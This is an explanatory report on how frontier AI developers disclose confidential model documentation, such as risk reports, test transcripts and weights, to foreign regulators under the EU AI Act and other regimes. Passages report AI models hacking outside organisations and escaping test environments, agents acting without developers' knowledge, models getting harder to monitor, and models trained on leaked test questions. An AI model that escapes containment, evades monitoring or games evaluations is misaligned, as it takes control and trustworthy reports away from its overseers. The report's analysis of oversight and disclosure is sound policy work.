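# Confidential disclosure of frontier AI model documentation to foreign regulators

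## What is disclosed, to whom, and what can go wrong

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish some of what they know about them and keep the rest secret, but governments want to see some of the secret material. The usual compromise is confidential disclosure, in which the developer gives non-public material to a government body that accepts limits on copying, using and sharing it. If that body belongs to another country, the material's protection depends on foreign law and foreign officials, and the developer's own government may object to the transfer.

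In August 2026 the European Commission sent its first formal demands for information under the EU AI Act to developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco.

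To give a full answer on theft, the developer would have to explain where it stores the model, who can reach it, which checks a thief must get past and which of those checks still have gaps. The Commission cannot judge the protection without that detail, which would also be useful to a thief.

The difference between a model's weights and its documentation matters for much of this field. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Model documentation is written material on a model's design, training, testing, risks and safeguards. The home government is the government of the country where the developer is based, and a foreign authority is a regulator or government testing body outside that country. Whether an authority is foreign therefore depends on the developer. The Commission is a foreign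 authority for OpenAI and for the Chinese companies that, according to dpa, received its demands, but not for the French developer Mistral.

### The materials, in order of harm

The harm from a leak depends on what the reader can do with the material and whether the developer can repair the damage. A developer cannot take back a stolen model, but it can redesign a security system or change a launch date if the details leak.

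Public summaries are the least risky documents to disclose, because rivals can already read them. They consist of safety policies, the test summaries that accompany a release, and the summary of training data that the AI Act requires. A regulator learns from them what the company is willing to claim in public, and can later compare private documents with those claims. But the summaries often lack detail. Euractiv reported that many developers have supplied only sketchy training-data summaries or none. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

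Technical documentation covers how the developer built the model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, went through what a developer could report before training starts, including the dates, the computing power, the data and the location of the computers. Much of the value for a regulator lies in comparison. Training time, computing power, amount of data and expected capability hang together, because larger inputs yield more capable models in a fairly regular way (researchers call these regularities scaling laws). If the four agree, each becomes more credible. If they do not, the regulator has a question to ask. A made-up example shows the principle. Take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that rate for 90 days:

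100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

A developer that reported those chips and dates but a total of 3 × 10^25 would have to explain a factor of ten.

A rival can use the same figures to estimate costs, performance and release dates, and might bring its own launch forward. A description of the data shows which sources a developer has bought or built. Belfield records an allegation that it could also reveal copyrighted works and so give evidence to people suing the company. The location of the computers is less sensitive than it may seem, because satellite images already show the power supply of large sites. Belfield would still share it only with trusted governments where publication raised the risk of attack.

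A full risk report contains the developer's findings on what dangerous things the model can do, how close it comes to the company's own danger thresholds, and how well the safeguards held in tests. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to meeting the AI Act's duties, give the AI Office such a document, called a Model Report. A regulator learns from it whether the decision to release the model was justified. A rival learns what the model can do and how the developer measures it, and an attacker learns which defences are weak. Belfield proposes telling the public only whether security is sufficient, while also telling a trusted government the individual security measures and the company's place on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

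Some of this material is secret only temporarily. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Commission officials told reporters that the companies had informed them before the incidents became public (Foo, 2026). A leak between the two disclosures could have exposed a weakness before anyone had fixed it.

Raw test transcripts are the complete record of what testers typed and what the model answered or did. They let a regulator check the developer's conclusions, including whether the scoring was right, whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether the model failed at a task or refused it. They are also the first material on the scale that an outsider could use directly to cause harm. A transcript of a successful hacking test may contain a working attack, and a record of how testers got past a safeguard shows others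 how to do it again. The order of the scale holds for typical files but not for every file, since a single page on making a pathogen more dangerous could do more damage than a whole archive of source code.

Source code, the software for training, running and monitoring a model, lets a regulator check whether a documented safeguard has been implemented. It would also save a rival years of engineering, and much of it will carry over to the developer's next models. An attacker can search it for flaws. However, nobody can run the model from the code alone, because that also requires the weights.

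With the weights, an authority could run any test it chose and study the model's inner workings without the developer watching. A thief who obtained them would have the product itself and could remove its safeguards by training it further. The developer could not fix the stolen copy, so authorities should inspect weights by methods that leave no copy behind.

### Who receives the material

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different purposes. Developers of the most capable ones, classed as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, have extra testing, reporting and security duties. Lucilla Sioli, the office's director, said in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* that from 2 August 2026 the Commission could request information, obtain access to models for evaluation and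 impose fines. According to dpa, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no comparable power. It is part of the government's technology department and tests frontier models with developers' permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, does similar work and also began with voluntary agreements. For an American developer, only AISI is a foreign body.

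A regulator with legal power can set the questions and the deadline, and can fine a developer that refuses. A tester that depends on consent, such as AISI, must negotiate both, and a developer that dislikes a finding or suspects a leak can offer less next time. This probably gives AISI a stronger everyday motive for discretion than the AI Office, which can compel an answer even from a company that no longer trusts it. Depending on consent also means that the developer decides how far the examination goes.

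In May 2026, before the European Commission's powers took effect, a Commission spokesman said OpenAI was offering access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to the radio station KFGO. The Commission sent formal requests after judging OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of reporting by Euronews.

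Developers have also made a general promise to share information, though mainly with their home governments in mind. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to share details unsuitable for publication with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body", as quoted by Belfield. The word "including" leaves room for foreign regulators, but the passage does not oblige companies to treat them as trusted.

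### How material travels onward

Onward disclosure occurs whenever the material passes from the authority that received it to someone else, whether by the authority's choice, under legal compulsion or through a leak.

Confidential information could leak most directly through staff and contractors. The number of people with access can be fairly small. Some 40 people worked on AI safety at the Commission before its powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But people change jobs, and AI companies want to hire specialists who can read a risk report. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for those who move to or from the industry. These periods would also give some of what a person remembers time to become outdated.

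Confidential information can leak even when few people have access to it. In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, and described some of the questions it had asked them. The sources withheld their names because the information was confidential. Bloomberg did not identify their employers, so the leak may not have come from the Commission, and it concerned the procedure rather than the companies' technical files. Still, confidential information from this kind of exchange reached the press within months.

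Sister agencies are a second route. Agence Europe reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office and had been offered access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A developer may also worry about other Commission departments, because the Commission polices competition. In July 2026 it fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of the largest online platforms, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) noted. A company that explains its costs and release plans to a safety official has reason to ask who else at the Commission may see them.

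The material may also go to other governments. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office enforces the AI Act together with national authorities, which oversee most AI systems other than the general-purpose models themselves. Each additional government has its own staff, computers and secrecy rules, and some have a domestic AI company that would profit from the contents. The developer may have no agreement with any authority other than the one it dealt with.

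Parties to legal proceedings can obtain material through the courts. If a developer challenges a fine, the authority has to support its decision with evidence, and other parties to the case may ask to see it. Litigants can also request documents directly from the developer. American claimants often ask for whatever a defendant has already given to regulators, so a document written for the European Commission may end up before a court in California without any breach by the Commission. The risk is greatest for descriptions of training data, which copyright holders have an obvious interest in seeing.

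Rivals and journalists can file public-records requests. A 2001 EU law lets citizens and residents request documents that the Commission holds, and freedom-of-information laws in Britain and the United States cover AISI and CAISI. These laws contain exceptions for commercial secrets. The developer can argue that one applies, but an official, and sometimes a judge, decides.

Finally, the files can be stolen. Each authority that keeps a copy gives thieves another place to break into, and they need to breach only the least secure one. An authority that holds files from several developers is also a more valuable target than any one of those developers. Virkkunen's question about AI systems that steal models also applies to the authority's own computers if it plans to use them to run the kind of model that has already broken out of its developer's test environment.

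### What secrecy costs the authority

The simplest protection against all these routes is to give the authority less information, or to let it read without keeping anything, but both limits reduce what it can check. Blacking out the computing power in a technical file stops a rival from estimating the developer's costs, but it also stops the regulator from comparing that figure with the chips, dates and capability. If only two officials may read a report, and only on the company's premises, their colleagues cannot test its reasoning or reread it when a later incident casts doubt on it.

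Brundage and colleagues turn this relation into four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and at the highest they have seen enough to rule out serious deception. The first level matches best practice in January 2026, when the upper two were not yet feasible for technical and organisational reasons. Some European campaigners see the same weakness in the AI Act. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society and other groups argue that the law's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the means to verify claims about computing power and test results.

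More access would not close every gap in what regulators know. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a developer's safety claims rest on decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires companies to disclose these as decisions. A regulator could read every file and still not find them. Companies also cannot disclose problems they have not noticed. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said in November 2026 that developers were sometimes unaware of what their own agents (AI systems that act with some independence) were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

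The authority also has secrets to protect, above all its test methods. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model on them, deliberately or because the text accidentally ends up in the training data, and a good score then reflects that preparation. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and to protect the criteria against gaming. Questions in weapons-related tests may also contain information that a government keeps classified. The general procedure can still be public while the actual questions stay secret, as with a school examination. Virkkunen explained in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* that the Commission's first requests to companies came with guidance on how outside evaluation should work.

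When an authority wants to test a model, it is hard to keep both the model's weights and the test questions secret. The developer can record the questions if the test runs on its computers, while running the test on the authority's computers requires the authority to hold the weights. The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, etailment reported, but the Commission declined to give details.

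## How a regulator obtains the documents

Most of the documents exist before the Commission asks for them, because the AI Act requires developers to write them and keep them up to date. Developers send a few to the AI Office automatically. They keep the rest until the Commission sends a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers under Article 91 of the Act.

### What developers must write down

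Article 53 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. The documentation must give basic facts such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and release date. It must also cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the training data, the amount of computation, the training time and the energy consumed. A regulator can therefore compare the computation with the training time and the data without requesting anything beyond this documentation.

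For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires developers to document their evaluation methods and results, and their adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 55 requires these developers to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The article doesn't list any documents, but a developer could hardly prove compliance without written records.

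Article 53 exempts developers from these duties if they publish a model's weights and architecture under a free licence, unless the model carries systemic risk. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's Code of Practice turns the contents of Annex XI into a Model Documentation Form, which shows whether each item is meant for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build products on the model. Under the Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, so an investigator can compare what a developer had on file at launch with what it wrote after an incident. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must show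 the Commission another adequate way of complying.

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there before releasing a model, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Under Article 54, the representative keeps a copy of the Annex XI file available to the authorities for ten years. For an American developer, a second company, often a law firm or a compliance service, therefore holds the file before any official asks to see it, and must protect it as well as the developer does.

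### What arrives without a request

The Commission first learns of a model when the developer notifies it that the model meets the threshold for systemic risk, normally 10^25 operations of training computation. The developer must do this within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

Signatories of the Code then send the AI Office two larger documents: their Safety and Security Framework, which is their general plan for managing severe risks, and a Model Report for the individual model. They must send the Framework unredacted within five business days of confirming it. Under Measure 7.7 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the Model Report is due by the time the developer places the model on the market, and later updates are due within five business days. A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers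 the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the risks.

The AI Office may therefore see the complete report three weeks after the public first uses the model. The Code does not require the company to delay the launch until an official has read the report. This limits the harm a leak of release plans could do, but it also means the office usually examines a decision the company has already made.

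The signatory must also send the Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws that bind it require them. The exception covers laws outside Europe too, so an American developer could redact test results on nuclear weapons that the US government had classified. It could not redact its training costs or a weak safeguard merely because a leak would be embarrassing. A request from its own government would not justify redactions either, unless the request was legally binding. However, the AI Office cannot read the redacted text to check whether a law required its removal.

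Serious incidents have a separate timetable. Under the Code, a developer must file its first report within two to fifteen days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, the limit is five days.

Developers submit incident reports, Frameworks and Model Reports through EU SEND, an online filing platform that, according to the European Commission, protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of the submissions.

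### What the Commission may ask for

The AI Office must request everything else. Before sending a request, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer under Article 91, and for the first year it relied mainly on such talks, with mixed results. An official complained in March that large developers hesitated to share information, even the training-data summary that the law already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's guidance was that formal powers would follow where voluntary talks proved insufficient.

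In a formal request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. It can request the documentation that developers keep under Articles 53 and 55, or "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance, as reproduced in RGPD's *Power to request documentation and information*. The second category is much broader because it includes information that no existing document contains. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request, but only for information that is necessary and proportionate to the panel's own tasks.

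The Model Documentation Form sets a narrower limit, allowing the AI Office to request only the items on the form that are strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office, and can do so only when they strictly need an item for their own supervision, for example to check a medical product built on someone else's model. Article 78 of the Act, which mainly concerns secrecy, also restricts authorities to data they strictly need.

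How much protection this gives depends on the request. The Commission can easily justify asking how a developer guards its weights, since Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity. It would struggle to connect a demand for next year's prices with any duty in the Act. Most disputes will probably be over less clear-cut requests, for entire archives of test transcripts or internal messages when a sample might do. The duty to assess systemic risk is so broad that the Commission could call almost any document about a model's behaviour relevant. The developer would do better to argue that the request goes beyond what is necessary for its stated purpose, which is one reason the Commission has to state that purpose in writing.

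### Deadline and delivery

Article 91 lets the Commission decide how many days a developer has to respond. The procedural rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), require it to take account of all the interests concerned. The period starts on the working day after the request arrives, which is normally Monday for a request that arrives on a Friday. A developer that needs longer must give its reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether a delay would harm the investigation.

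Article 14 of the regulation governs delivery. Developers send documents digitally, with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equal to a handwritten one. The Commission counts a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement, so a developer that files late on the last day depends on the Commission to reply before midnight. Developers may use registered post only if digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, and may deliver by hand only if the post fails too. They cannot choose paper just to avoid uploading their most sensitive files.

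Files that the Commission cannot open, that carry an unverifiable signature or that contain "viruses, malware or other threats" count as not received. The Commission must tell the sender about the problem and allow a reasonable time to fix it. If its filters treated the working attack in a hacking transcript as malware, the developer would not have delivered one of the documents that investigators most wanted. The developer could avoid this by agreeing on a format with the Commission beforehand, or by replacing the working code with a description.

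The same article also covers information that flows continuously, for instance through an API (a connection between two computer programs). The Commission decides how and for how long the developer shares it, and may first ask the developer to suggest a method. This could give the AI Office live monitoring data instead of a finished report. Article 14 is mainly about proving who sent a document and when it arrived. It contains no rule on encryption, so whether a transfer stays secret depends on the platform the Commission provides.

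### What a developer may hold back

Developers must hand over documentation even if it contains trade secrets. Article 53 expressly covers such documentation, which the Commission must then protect. A developer can mark passages as confidential, but this only affects who besides the Commission may read them.

Legal privilege, which protects communications between a client and a lawyer, is a stronger ground. Neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation mentions it, but the EU's Court of Justice has treated it as a general principle since *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982), a competition case. It applies only if the communication serves the client's defence and the lawyer is independent and entitled to practise in Europe. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the court confirmed that messages with a company's in-house lawyers do not qualify, because an employee is less independent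 than an outside lawyer.

No court has yet applied these rulings to the AI Act, but the protection there is probably no weaker, since the fines are similar in kind. Suppose a San Francisco developer's model breaks into another firm's computers, and the developer asks its legal department and an American law firm to investigate. US privilege would normally cover much of their advice. Under these EU rulings, however, the in-house emails would have no protection, and the American firm's memo would be at risk unless European lawyers had also taken part. If the developer voluntarily gave the memo to a European regulator, it could also lose the privilege at home, because most US federal appeals courts hold that voluntarily showing a privileged document to a government waives the privilege against other parties.

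Privilege protects legal advice but not the underlying facts, so the developer could withhold a lawyer's opinion on whether the incident broke the law but not the server logs the opinion relied on. Labelling a document "privileged" is not enough. In competition cases, a company must support its claim with enough information about the document's author, recipient and purpose. If the Commission disagrees, it can leave the disputed document in a sealed envelope until a court decides.

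*Orkem v Commission* (1989) provides a related protection. The Commission may not force a company to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement, although it can require existing documents that prove one. If the ruling applies here, a developer would have to say what its monitoring system recorded but could decline to say whether it had neglected its duty to monitor.

### Fines

Article 101 allows a fine if a developer intentionally or negligently ignores a request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the maximum is the same as for other breaches by these developers. It is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million.

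The word "incomplete" matters most when a company does not know the full answer, as can happen with incidents that its own agents cause. A developer that reported four incidents when there had been six might not have lied, but the Commission could still ask whether it had been negligent in missing the other two. The safest reply explains how the company searched and what it could not determine from its records.

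Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in the annexes. It normally has five years from the infringement to act. Under the implementing regulation, each new request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, excluding time spent in court.

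### The first requests

The first letters went out on Monday 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers from outside the EU. Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers "this week", which fits that date. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the same day that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, which is less likely because the requests had been in the news for three days by then. Mondaq's date may come from a statement that Virkkunen posted that weekend, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quoted.

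Reports also differ on the number of recipients. A Commission spokesman said that questions on two subjects had gone to more than 30 companies. Euractiv and Mondaq apply that number to the copyright questions alone, which went to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not replied to informal approaches. Virkkunen later told TVN24 that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about twenty on copyright. Her figures roughly add up to the spokesman's total, so the demand for sensitive security information probably reached only about ten companies.

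The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and the meaning of "simple" is disputed. In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers and misleads the Commission. To compel a reply, the Commission must adopt a formal decision. Mondaq explains that the AI Act now makes the same distinction for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, meaning finished products such as chatbots. Agence Europe had reported this exemption from the duty to answer when it was still in a draft by the member states.

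For the models themselves, however, Article 91 obliges the developer to supply the information, without distinguishing between simple and formal requests, and Article 101 penalises a failure to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* and Mondaq both interpret the law this way. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen also said that requests would become mandatory. But Euractiv reported that a developer that does not respond receives a second request, and risks a fine only if it ignores that one too.

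Developers probably had to answer the August letters, and the Commission probably intended to give a warning before it punished anyone. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes the spokesman as declining to name the companies because these were simple requests and the dialogue with all of them continued. He seems to have used "simple" in its everyday sense, but the label could still matter in court. A developer can normally challenge only an act that binds it, so the Commission would struggle to argue both that a simple request was too informal to challenge and that ignoring it deserved a fine.

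The companies did reply, and by 9 November the AI Office was analysing the answers, Virkkunen told ECO. On 6 November, it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

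These questions help explain why the Commission had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed the incident reports the law required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. A report on a single incident can be accurate and complete without showing whether the incident was isolated or part of a pattern.

It remains unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, so a developer could argue that files on an unreleased model are not necessary for assessing compliance. The Commission counters that the duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, which in its guidelines begins with the main training run.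 Its argument is stronger for a model that customers were already using when the test went wrong. Despite the doubt, the Commission planned the formal proceedings that Bloomberg reported in December.

### South Korea and China

South Korea can also require documents from foreign developers. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Developers of models above a computation threshold, set by the implementing decree at 10^26 operations, must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, who files the results for them. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand further documents and send officials to inspect the company's premises and records.

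The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A large developer would barely notice such a sum, and is more likely to comply to keep good relations with the ministry and its Korean customers than to avoid the fine.

China asks companies for documentation before a service opens. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. During an inspection, they must explain the source, size and type of their training data, the rules for labelling it and how the algorithm works, and must give officials technical help. Inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential.

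The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those run from abroad, and the authorities can have a foreign service blocked if it does not comply. This gives them leverage only over companies that want to enter the Chinese market. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so they do not have to file there. In Europe, both companies could be fined and lose customers if they refuse to answer the Commission.

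## What the EU may pass on, and to whom

The Commission has to keep a developer's documents secret, but it may still have to show them to outsiders. A national authority may need them to investigate a product, a company may need them to defend itself against a fine, and members of the public may ask for them under EU transparency law.

To see how these cases differ, suppose an American developer, Company A, sends the AI Office a report on whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The main part describes the tests and gives the scores. A chapter on safeguards explains how testers got past some of them. An appendix reproduces conversations in which the model correctly identified mistakes in a laboratory procedure. The appendix is the most dangerous part, because it could help someone start an epidemic.

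### The duty of secrecy

Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Union's *Article 78 Confidentiality* (2024), requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. In particular, they must protect trade secrets, investigations, public and national security, and classified information. This duty covers all of Company A's report, because the test methods are trade secrets and the appendix concerns public security, even if the appendix has no commercial value.

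Authorities must also store the report securely and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The article sets no fixed deadline for deletion, and since the Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, it could justify keeping the report for at least that long.

The duty has exceptions. Trade secrets are not protected where the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosure, for example when a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may exchange information with each other, issue warnings, and hand over evidence where national criminal law requires it. They may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The AI Office could therefore warn national authorities that Company A's model gives dangerous help without sending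 them the appendix.

The Code of Practice does not add to these protections, because it consists of commitments by developers and cannot bind the Commission. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) only noted that anyone who receives information from the Model Documentation Form must keep it confidential and secure under Article 78.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids officials and members of EU institutions and committees to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, especially about companies, their business relations or their costs. This duty continues after they leave. An official who joins one of Company A's rivals can use the general expertise gained at the AI Office but may not describe A's test methods. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), the EU's General Court held that professional secrecy covers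 information if only a few people know it, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and its owner has an interest worth protecting. The unpublished parts of Company A's report would meet all three conditions.

If the Commission breaks its duty, the injured party can sue it for damages. In the 1970s Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission internal documents about the company's sales practices. The Commission later handed copies to the company, which used them to identify him, and he went to prison in Switzerland. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half his losses, because he had also been careless. Damages could compensate Company A for lost sales but would not make a leaked laboratory procedure secret again.

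The Commission's advisers may also read the report. The Act's scientific panel has up to 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires them to sign a declaration of confidentiality and comply with Article 339. If the panel wants the Commission to request documents from a developer, at least a third of its members must support the request, and the AI Office must approve it. Only the expert leading the task and the appointed contributors, normally two, then get access, for a limited time and through a secure system. The lead expert must first describe how they will protect the material, and the AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

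About three panel members would therefore see a document that Company A supplied in response to such a request. The regulation does not require the AI Office to tell the company who the members are or ask its opinion. The only penalty in the regulation for an expert who breaks the secrecy rules is dismissal from the panel.

### When a national authority asks

Suppose a German company sells a device that uses Company A's model to diagnose infections. The German authority responsible for such products suspects that the model makes mistakes about viruses. It asks for the model's test results, but the device maker doesn't have them and Company A refuses to supply them.

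The authority can then ask the AI Office for the information under Article 75(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Union's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024). The authority must explain why it needs the information and show that it has made all appropriate efforts to get it. The product must also be a high-risk AI system, the Act's category for uses such as medical devices and recruitment. If these conditions are met, the AI Office must supply the relevant information without delay, and within 30 days.

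The AI Office decides what is relevant. The article refers to information rather than documents, so the office could send only the model's scores on questions about viruses. The German authority has no obvious need for the safeguards chapter or the appendix, because neither would show whether the device gives correct diagnoses.

Article 75 does not give Company A a right to advance notice or a chance to object. The company can better protect itself beforehand by putting the appendix in a separate file and explaining the danger, so that an official working to a 30-day deadline is less likely to forward it by mistake. Company A could also give the scores directly to the German authority, which would then not need to get them from the AI Office. The company would then choose what to send.

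The German authority will hold its own copy of whatever the AI Office sends it. Article 78 also binds that authority, but its computers may be less secure, and national transparency laws apply to the documents it holds. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, also lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain any documentation that a market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products) holds under the Act, if they need it for their work. An equality body investigating whether the device works worse for some ethnic groups could therefore ask for the scores.

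The national authority might also want to use what it learns for another purpose. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a 1992 case about Spanish banks, in which the Commission had passed information from its competition investigations to national authorities. The court ruled that the authorities could not use the information as evidence in their own cases, but could treat it as a reason to open an investigation. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, Company A's report could lead an authority to ask questions, even though the authority could not use the report as evidence.

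The situation in this example could not arise until the duties for high-risk systems start, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Before then, national authorities have few investigations for which they could need Article 75(3).

The July amendments widened information sharing about AI systems that the AI Office supervises itself, such as a chatbot made by the developer of the underlying model. If the office appoints outside experts to help monitor such a system, it must share the resulting information with the relevant national authorities, even if they have not tried to get it elsewhere. All of them may use the information only for the purposes of the AI Act.

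If a chatbot is part of a very large online platform, the Commission also supervises it under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, the Commission may use information obtained under either the AI Act or the Digital Services Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but creates no rights, so a developer would be safer relying on the binding rule that restricts use of its files to the AI Act's purposes.

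### When another company defends itself

Suppose the Commission accuses a second developer, Company B, of testing its model's biological risks too superficially, and cites Company A's report as an example of more careful work. Company B wants to check whether the comparison is fair, and EU law gives the company a right to see the evidence against it.

Under Article 8 of the European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026, B can see the file only after it has received the preliminary findings. B itself then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. B's employees might learn which risks Company A tested for but not how it designed the tests.

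B's outside advisers see much more, because the Commission gives them every document in its file without redactions. By default, they can therefore read the chapter on safeguards and the appendix. Competition lawyers call this arrangement a confidentiality ring. It lets people B trusts examine the evidence without giving B its rival's secrets.

The Commission controls who joins the ring. B must name its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts in advance, and they must accept the Commission's terms of disclosure. These advisers may not be B's employees when the Commission sets the terms. They may not reveal the documents or their contents to anyone who has not signed the terms, including B's own staff, and they may use them only in this case or in related proceedings under the AI Act. For example, an adviser who found evidence of copyright infringement in Company A's documents could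 not use it in a copyright suit. The Commission also chooses whether the advisers read the documents electronically or at its premises.

The regulation does not prohibit an adviser from taking a job with B or one of its competitors, and such moves may not be rare, since AI companies want to hire these specialists. An adviser who takes such a job during the investigation or in the three years after it must tell the Commission, give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents, and continue to keep the contents secret.

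In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the ring, or redact parts of it, but only after finding that the harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's importance to the defence. This test suits trade secrets better than dangerous biology, because the regulation mentions only harm to the supplier, while the public is most at risk from the appendix.

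The Commission could probably still withhold the appendix. Article 78 requires it to protect public security, and an implementing regulation cannot override the Act on which it is based. Company A should still describe the harm it would itself suffer, such as lawsuits and lost customers after an attack. It can add that B loses little, since B's experts can use the methods and scores to judge how thorough the tests were, without the laboratory details.

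Within a week of getting access, B's advisers may ask the Commission to let additional outsiders read a document, or to give B a version without the confidential parts. They must show that B cannot properly defend itself otherwise. The Commission then asks Company A to agree, and decides itself if A refuses.

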